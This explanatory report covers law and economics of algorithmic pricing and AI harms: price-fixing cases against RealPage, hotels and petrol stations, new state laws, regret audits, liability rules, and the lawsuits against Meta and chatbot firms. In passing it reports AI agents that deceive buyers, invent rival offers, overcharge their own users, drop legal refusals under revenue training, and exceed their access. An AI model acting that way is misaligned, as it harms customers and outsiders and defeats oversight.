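| Rivals give private data to one vendor, whose software recommends prices to all of them | Courts may infer an agreement | RealPage, Atlantic City hotels |
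| Rivals knowingly use the same software but don't pool private data | Usually legal without other evidence of an agreement | Las Vegas hotels |
| Each firm's own software learns to keep prices high | Legal | Calvano and colleagues' simulated firms |

In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's US marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out their agreement. The next year, the UK's competition authority fined Trod, another online poster seller, for a similar arrangement. The software made little legal difference in either case, because people had already agreed not to compete.

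Cases where rivals use the same pricing vendor are harder to judge because the rivals may never speak to each other. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. To prove price-fixing, a plaintiff must also show a rim, an agreement that connects the sellers. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, suggested imagining the software as a man named Bob. If Bob couldn't legally collect every seller's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge, the software probably can't either.

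US courts seem to be settling on the pooling of private data as the dividing line, according to Holland & Knight (2026). They tend to dismiss claims that rivals conspired through shared software if no private data was pooled. In the Third Circuit case, the International Center for Law & Economics supported the hotels and asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same formulas in a spreadsheet. The judges accepted that courts should not outlaw a whole industry's use of one program, but thought the hotels' alleged conduct went much further.

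Knowingly using a shared system may be riskier in Europe. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agents whose common booking system had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agents who knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in, unless they objected or otherwise rebutted the presumption. That reasoning doesn't cover separate programs that learn high prices without any message. Recent European enforcement has concentrated on other conduct, and the cases that Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) highlights for the third quarter of 2026 involve bid rigging, concealed evidence and misleading information in a merger review.

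### RealPage

RealPage is the largest US provider of commercial software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage used this data to train its models of supply and demand and to recommend rents for particular apartments.

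The government also said that some of the software's features pushed rents up. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, but it enforced only the floor. For example, the model might be equally likely to suggest $1,700 or $2,300 when the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If the software raises the low suggestion to $1,800 and leaves the high one alone, the average recommendation rises from $2,000 to $2,050. RealPage also held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

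The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords had illegally agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their pricing. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's running page on the case, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). Newsday reported that under the terms, the company paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement is a consent decree, which a court can enforce.

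| Subject | What the decree requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | RealPage can use the landlord's own data and public data, but not rivals' private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local patterns | Existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones can't distinguish areas within the country |
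| Floors and ceilings | Prices must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, and each landlord sets the percentage |
| Accepting recommendations | RealPage can't require or reward acceptance |
| Oversight | A monitor checks compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the code |

The decree lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. One critic, quoted by Common Dreams, called it a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. The decree does leave open the possibility of coordinating prices this way, and Fish and colleagues' language-model agents kept prices high using only visible prices and their own sales. But rivals' current leases and renewal offers reveal much more than advertised rents do, so losing access to them should make coordination harder.

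Renters obtained far more money by settling private lawsuits. A federal court has approved those settlements, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The landlords Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, according to Courthouse News and Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a decree with another landlord, Willow Bridge, and explained the decree in a second *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

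RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims moot. The court still let the states' case continue, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2 October 2026). Morrison Foerster lists RealPage and three landlords as the remaining defendants.

In separate litigation, a Tennessee judge ruled that Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders, but can't claim damages for residents because the private settlements bar those claims (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District also has its own case, in which a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

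### Two casino cities, one vendor

Cendyn sells hotels a pricing program called Rainmaker. Guests sued casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City over their use of Cendyn's software, and trial judges dismissed both cases. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nevada and other western states, upheld the Las Vegas dismissal in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. In July the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived the Atlantic City case. It was the first federal appeals court to let claims of this kind proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

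The Third Circuit had to assume that the guests' factual allegations were true. The guests say that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its private prices and occupancy, knowing that its competitors did too. Rainmaker combined the data, recommended new prices several times a day and loaded them into the hotels' booking systems. The hotels could override a price only with special permission, and Cendyn scored them on how often they did. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations.

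The hotels argued that this freedom to override meant there was no agreement. The judges replied that firms can agree to fix prices even if they don't always charge the agreed prices. The trial judge had also wanted a clearer account of how the program exchanged data, but the Third Circuit thought it unfair to require this of guests who hadn't yet had a chance to obtain internal evidence from the hotels and Cendyn.

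The guests argue that an empty room is unusually costly for a casino, because guests also gamble. A casino-hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its prices. Instead, the Atlantic City hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges could think of no explanation for this pricing except collusion.

There may be innocent explanations, however. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022. Gambling's share of the industry's revenue also fell from about 72% in the 2017 report to 55% in the 2019 report, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%, according to official figures cited in the ruling. If gambling brings in a smaller share of revenue, hotels have less reason to offer cheap rooms to attract gamblers, although higher room prices could themselves explain part of the shift. Evidence about how the program worked and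 how managers set prices could help decide between these explanations.

A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important difference between the Atlantic City and Las Vegas cases. The appeals also raised different legal questions. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, and argued on appeal only that each hotel's contract with Cendyn restrained trade. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* therefore describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first appellate decision to squarely address what plaintiffs must allege about a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

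The two decisions may therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) still think the Supreme Court could take up the issue. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their case. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, has pointed out that prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

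### What the new state laws forbid

California's AB 325 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). There is no exception for public data (Alston & Bird, 2025).

Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2026) reproduces the law's two prohibitions. The first bars using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy that violates California's existing antitrust law. The second bars using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the algorithm's recommended price or term for the same or similar products in California.

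The ban on conspiracies adds little, because conspiracies were already illegal. The ban on coercion goes further, since it doesn't require an agreement, but the law doesn't define coercion. A vendor that punished hotels for overriding its prices might be liable, while one that only offered good advice probably would not be. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs only have to make a conspiracy plausible and don't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. Lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal to ban algorithms that use competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

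New York went further, but only for housing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate landlords, processing them, and recommending rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

New York's law bars anyone from knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing algorithmic pricing software. It also bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents or other lease terms based on the software's recommendations. The law treats a landlord who does this as having made an unlawful agreement, so the state needn't prove a separate understanding between landlords. Because the law's definition of the software includes historical data and the training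 of algorithms, it could cover software that complies with RealPage's federal decree.

On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked New York's rule for landlords after RealPage argued that the rule violated the right to free speech. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge considered the software's recommendations commercial speech. A state can restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. The judge called the decision a "close call", and New York has asked her to reconsider (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*). If her reasoning stands, other laws that restrict pricing recommendations could face the same challenge.

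In an early test of California's law, drivers sued companies including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP and 7-Eleven in June 2026. Together, the companies run more than 1,700 petrol stations in the state. According to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026), the drivers allege that a pricing tool from Kalibrate used shared confidential data and raised petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon. They estimate that each extra cent costs California drivers about $134 million a year.

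The alleged pooling makes the petrol case more like the Atlantic City case than the Las Vegas one. The drivers will also have to separate the tool's effect on prices from that of the conflict with Iran, during which petrol had already passed $7 a gallon in some areas.

### Auditing prices instead of looking for an agreement

None of these laws clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. Some researchers would judge the programs by their behaviour instead. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a statistical test of a firm's own pricing data. The test is based on regret, the extra profit the firm could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

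In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, each firm earns 0.323 per round if both charge 1.78. A firm could have earned 0.355 by charging about 1.61 while its rival charged 1.78, so its regret, the extra profit it missed, is 0.032, or 10% of its profit. If both charge the competitive price of 1.473, regret is zero. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version of the regret test that separately checks each price the program charged. The test also requires a program to try enough different prices to show how buyers respond.

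An auditor can apply this test without reading the code, finding a conspiracy or deciding whether a program is threatening its rival. The test also catches programs that keep prices high because they never learned to undercut, so it avoids the dispute over whether Q-learning programs really retaliate.

However, the test depends on knowing the firm's costs. If each product costs 1.2 to make instead of 1, the competitive price in the simulated market is about 1.65. Two honest firms with costs of 1.2 would have the same prices and sales as two firms with costs of 1 that had stopped competing and charged 1.65. An auditor who underestimates costs will accuse the honest firms, and one who believes inflated costs will clear the firms that stopped competing. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge in a 2025 follow-up that a program could pass by behaving as if its costs were higher, and suggest limiting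 the audit to costs that are reasonable for the industry.

Firms can also fail a regret test without doing anything wrong. In the earlier example, where one firm sets its price weekly and its rival reacts within the hour, the slow firm charges 1.64. It could earn about 7% more by charging 1.50 if the fast firm's price stayed the same. But the fast firm would change its price in response, so the slow firm's price is sensible and its regret is misleading. Buyers do pay too much in this market, but it would be odd to punish the slow firm for having slower software.

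### Certification and limits on software

A regulator could also test pricing programs before firms use them. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit programs that sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals' behaviour. Examiners could give a program different price histories and see how it responds.

The simulations suggest that such a test would miss some programs and misclassify others. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs lost most of their extra profit when they met unfamiliar partners, so they might look competitive in a test and return to high prices in a live market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs responded to a rival's price rise with a cut, which is hard to interpret as punishment for undercutting. Small changes to a language model's instructions or input data can change its prices, so certifying the model alone would be of little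 use. Examiners would have to test the whole system and retest it after updates.

Limits on the data that pricing programs can access are easier to check, and RealPage's decree already includes some. They work best on private data, because competitors can usually see any price that shoppers can. Hiding a rival's public prices roughly halved the price increase in one of Bichler and colleagues' experiments, but hiding them from everyone would make it harder for shoppers to find the cheapest seller.

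Slowing the software down can remove one cause of high prices. If the weekly firm and its faster rival both had to set prices once a week at the same time, prices could fall back to the competitive level. But Calvano and colleagues' programs set prices at the same time and still learned to keep them high. A speed limit would also prevent useful price changes, such as a hotel cutting its price in the evening to fill empty rooms.

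Better forecasts can also encourage competition. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that accurate demand predictions give firms more reason to undercut rivals when buyers are willing to pay high prices. A broad ban on forecasting software could therefore make some high prices easier to maintain.

An audit is safer as a reason to investigate than as proof of guilt. A regulator could ask a firm with high regret to explain its costs, stock and pricing rules before deciding whether to restrict its software. In the United States, the regulator would probably need new legal powers to do this without evidence of an agreement.

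## Can liability and consumer law put the costs back on the firm?

When two firms' pricing programs stop competing without an agreement, the firms usually break no law, so they keep the extra profit. For other harms, such as a false sales pitch or a subscription that people start by mistake, a firm may owe damages or a fine. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to care about losses that its success metric leaves out.

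### Taxes, bargaining and penalties

Suppose a sales tactic earns a firm $10 million and costs other people $30 million. One solution is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the firm for the harm it does. A $30 million tax would turn the firm's gain into a $20 million loss, so it would drop the tactic. If the tactic did the same harm but earned $40 million, the firm would keep it, because the gain would exceed the harm. To set the tax, the government has to measure the harm, which is easier with factory smoke than with misled customers.

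Coase's alternative was bargaining. If the $30 million loss falls on three million customers, each loses $10. They could each pay the firm $5 to stop, which would leave both sides better off. But every customer would rather let the others pay, and a firm that could be paid to stop would have a reason to invent other harmful tactics.

Bargaining is more practical between a developer and a business that uses its model, because they already have a contract that can specify who pays for which failures. Gabison and Xian (2025) add in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable.

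Liability makes the firm pay afterwards, but only if someone catches it. The table assumes that this happens one time in five.

| Penalty when caught | Average cost to the firm | Average profit from the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million |
| $30 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $150 million | $30 million | −$20 million |

If the firm only has to pay victims what they lost, the tactic stays profitable, because four times in five the firm pays nothing. A $50 million penalty would remove the profit, but the penalty has to be $150 million for the firm to pay for the full harm on average. The difference matters if the firm finds a version of the tactic that does the same harm but earns $12 million, because that version would still be worth using with a $50 million penalty but not with a $150 million one.

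Delay reduces the present value of any penalty. If the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, $50 million paid five years from now is worth about $31 million today. The average cost falls to $6.2 million, which makes the tactic profitable again.

### How a lawsuit reaches the reward

The reward used to train the AI doesn't account for a lawsuit that arrives years later, so someone at the firm has to add the expected cost. A tactic that brings in a million extra sales at $10 profit each would earn the firm $10 million before any legal costs.

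An average penalty of $30 million then comes to $30 per sale. If managers subtract $30 whenever the model uses the tactic, each of these sales scores −$20, and training makes the model use the tactic less often.

Managers can subtract the $30 only if they can recognise the tactic in the model's output. Other safeguards, such as banning certain claims or auditing a sample of sales, also cost the firm money, so liability works only if managers would rather bear that cost than risk a penalty.

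The threat might instead persuade them to avoid getting caught. If they reduce the chance of that from one in five to one in twenty, even the $150 million penalty costs only $7.5 million on average, and the tactic becomes profitable again. Keeping fewer records and avoiding research into the harm would both help. When US states sued Meta over its effects on teenagers, they pointed to the company's own research on depression and anxiety. A cautious lawyer might advise another company not to do such research. Negligence law counters this to some extent, because a firm can be liable for harm it should have foreseen.

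### Who pays when an agent harms an outsider?

Suppose a shop rents a language model and fine-tunes it on sales. The model falsely tells a buyer that a heater is safe to leave on overnight, and a fire damages a neighbour's flat. The neighbour has never dealt with the shop, but might sue any of three parties besides the heater's manufacturer.

| Party | What it controls | Possible basis for a claim |
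|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original model, its safety tests and the warnings to businesses | Defective design or inadequate warnings, if the model counts as a product |
| Shop (operator) | The reward, the instructions and the checks on what the model says | Carelessness in training or supervising the model, or responsibility for what its sales agent says |
| Buyer (user) | How the heater is used | Carelessness, if the buyer had reason to doubt the advice |

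Product liability in the United States is strict, according to Gabison and Xian, so courts don't consider how careful the maker was. Anyone the product harms can sue any company in the supply chain. For a service, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian think negligence may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous, but the neighbour would then have to show that someone was careless.

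Employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs (vicarious liability). They can also be liable for their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would apply to a shop that trained its model on sales results and never checked the model's pitches to customers.

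The rule for human agents covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict. But some of the harm is becoming easier to foresee. After experiments like those in *Moloch's Bargain*, it is harder for a firm to claim nobody could have predicted that a model trained on sales would mislead buyers.

If the law for AI copied agency law too closely, a company could protect itself by not supervising its AI, because a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the heater case, the shop chose the reward and could have checked the claims, while the developer probably has more money and knows more about how fine-tuning weakens a model's protections.

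*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice about fares that its website's chatbot had given a passenger. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that passenger was a customer with a record of the conversation, while the neighbour may not know that a chatbot was involved.

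Harm is harder to trace when many agents work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. The household's network then turns out to be using a defence contractor's connection illegally, and nobody can tell which agent decided to do this. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs a way to link every AI action to a responsible human.

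They also think holding humans liable won't be enough, because agents will make many decisions that no person reviews. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the risk of paying damages would give them a reason to be careful.

This depends on AIs that plan ahead and act to keep their resources. A pricing program that learns only from last week's profit does neither. An A-corp with little money could also cause far more harm than it could pay for, unless the law required it to hold enough assets or insurance.

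### Loyal agents and law-abiding agents

The shopping agent that paid $450 for an item on sale at $425 cost its user $25 without the user knowing. *Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes a legal duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of agents like this, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose commissions and stop steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially hurt those users. They would also need consent before using people's data for anything beyond the task or taking certain high-stakes actions.

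Existing agency law probably doesn't create this duty. Software can't legally be an agent, and users don't have enough direct control over the companies behind it for those companies to count as their agents. Congress would have to create the duty. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would ban AI agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

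A duty of loyalty would do little for most people whose losses a revenue metric misses. Smith and colleagues would apply it only to agents that act on a user's behalf, so it wouldn't cover a shop's own sales chatbot or pricing program. It could even make things worse for outsiders, because a shopping agent that served only its user might invent rival offers to get a lower price, as some of the vending-machine agents did with their suppliers. Kolt argues that AI agents should serve a wider range of interests than loyalty to the user alone would allow, but leaves open how to weigh them.

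Desai and Riedl propose building the duties of human agents into AI models. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and find that alignment work has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors that Arbel and colleagues cite, argues that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws in general.

The main advantage of a law-abiding agent is that it acts before the harm occurs. If it refuses to make a false claim, no victim has to notice the harm, find a lawyer and wait for a verdict. A manager who is willing to risk a fine also can't get the agent to break the law.

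Many laws are vague, and an agent would have to judge when a sales pitch becomes misleading. Much of the harm described in earlier sections is legal, such as keeping prices high without an agreement or bargaining coffee farmers down to $4 a kilogram. And if a firm keeps training the agent on revenue, the agent may stop refusing to break the law.

### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, so it might cover a model that learned to manipulate from sales data. But an unwanted $15 subscription is unlikely to count as significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide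 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Other EU laws cover milder tactics. The Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, except where consumer or data protection law already applies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices by any business that deals with consumers.

The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so any new rules are a long way off.

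The revised Product Liability Directive will apply much sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. A business that substantially modifies a product can be held liable as its manufacturer, which might apply to some fine-tuning. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

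The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. The neighbour with the burnt flat could claim under it if the chatbot counted as defective. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who overpaid for a flight or subscribed by mistake.

### The rules in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. The FTC relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, so the law can cover the kind of losses that a revenue metric tends to miss.

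The FTC has not yet used this power much against disloyal AI. According to Smith and colleagues, its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". But the FTC has used its unfairness power against dark patterns, and the same reasoning could apply to an agent that secretly favours its owner's products.

Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but states have their own consumer protection laws. State rules on AI are less settled. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

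### Verdicts over addictive design

The largest case so far about a product built to hold people's attention relies on state consumer law. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and hidden the harm. Rossini (2026) explains in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the states sued over Meta's own design choices and statements because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

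Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August 2026, soon after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and Texas settled separately for over $1 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)).

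The main settlement comes to about $1.7 billion a year, while Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Rossini notes that Meta told investors to expect one quarterly expense and no other change to its financial forecasts. But most of Meta's revenue doesn't come from teenagers. These figures don't show how much the disputed features earned from teenagers, so they can't establish whether the payment removed the profit.

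The design changes may matter more than the money, because they don't depend on managers responding to a fine by changing what the recommender is rewarded for. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt from some of these restrictions. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personalised ranking. A recommender that Meta trains on time spent can't keep a teenager online past the limit, but it would still earn more reward for holding their attention until then.

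*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports other gaps. The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, although Meta must show prompts to take a break. An independent auditor gets access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding and the public is unlikely to see its reports. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants someone other than Meta to measure the harm young people experience.

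The settlement also addresses competition from rivals that don't adopt such limits. If Meta's main competitors accept similar limits and payments, Meta will owe about $5 billion of the total that it otherwise would not, and its own limits on teenagers will become stricter. This gives Meta less reason to fear that teenagers will move to TikTok. It also lets Meta impose costs on its competitors, and Rossini points out that Meta has a clear financial interest in doing so.

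Individual claims are continuing. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a girl through negligent design (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). It awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube's owner, Google. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies have appealed. The award is tiny for Meta, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and a thousand such awards would cost it $4.2 billion. New Mexico has also won judgments of more than $900 million against Meta, which Meta is challenging.

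School districts are suing as well, over what they spend on students' mental health. They are closer to third parties than the teenagers are, because their costs come from other people's use of the apps. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first such federal case in May 2026 and that the next is due in January 2027.

### Chatbot cases

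Lawsuits over chatbots are at an earlier stage. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026).

The best-known case concerned Character.AI, a companion app popular with teenagers. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide because of his intense relationships with the app's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused his death.

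OpenAI now faces many more claims. Florida had sued it by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states announced suits on 14 October and that many of their claims resemble those against Meta. These are allegations, and OpenAI may win or settle.

### Small losses and uncertain causes

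A harm can be large in total but too small for any one person to sue over. If the $30 million loss in the first example were spread evenly across ten million people, each would lose $3. Class actions and regulators can combine such claims, but only if someone notices the harm. A user who never sees the cheaper hotel will not complain about the more expensive one, so Smith and colleagues want agent companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC.

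Health harms are large enough to sue over but harder to trace to a cause. Suppose 10% of teenagers would become depressed without an app and 12% with it. Among 1,000 teenage users, 120 become depressed, 20 of them because of the app. Each of the 120 can show only a one-in-six chance that the app was responsible. If courts require the app to be the more likely cause, all 120 lose and the company pays nothing. If courts accept every claim, the company pays for six times as many cases as it caused.

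Courts could get closer to the true cost by awarding each person a sixth of their loss, though they rarely divide damages this way. States can avoid part of the problem by suing over deceptive conduct, because they then don't have to prove what made each child ill.

### Firms that can't pay

A firm can't pay more than it has. If the firm in the first example has only $20 million, a $150 million penalty costs it $4 million on average, and the tactic still earns $6 million. Small companies with few assets may therefore take the biggest risks.

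Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would seek a buyer under court supervision. Investors had valued it at over $1 billion in 2023. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, but it had also struggled to earn revenue, so the lawsuits can't fully explain its failure (Dupré, 2026, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone with an unpaid claim may have to compete with its other creditors for payment.

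Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid. It could also turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium that managers notice, if insurers can tell safe systems from risky ones and charge accordingly.

### When penalties are too high

A penalty that is too large can stop useful activity. The $150 million figure is right only if the firm escapes penalty four times in five. If regulators catch it every time, the firm pays five times the harm and would abandon a product that earned $100 million and did $30 million of damage. A chatbot company that expected to pay for every user who came to harm, whatever the cause, might stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, even with people it could have helped.

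Speech is a particular concern with social media and chatbots. Some observers objected that the states won terms from Meta that would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order imposed them (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

Strict standards can also change who builds a product. Agency law requires more care from agents with special skills, so a specialised medical or financial AI agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general one. Kolt worries that large developers would then leave specialised agents to smaller companies, which might build less safe ones and would be less able to pay for any harm.
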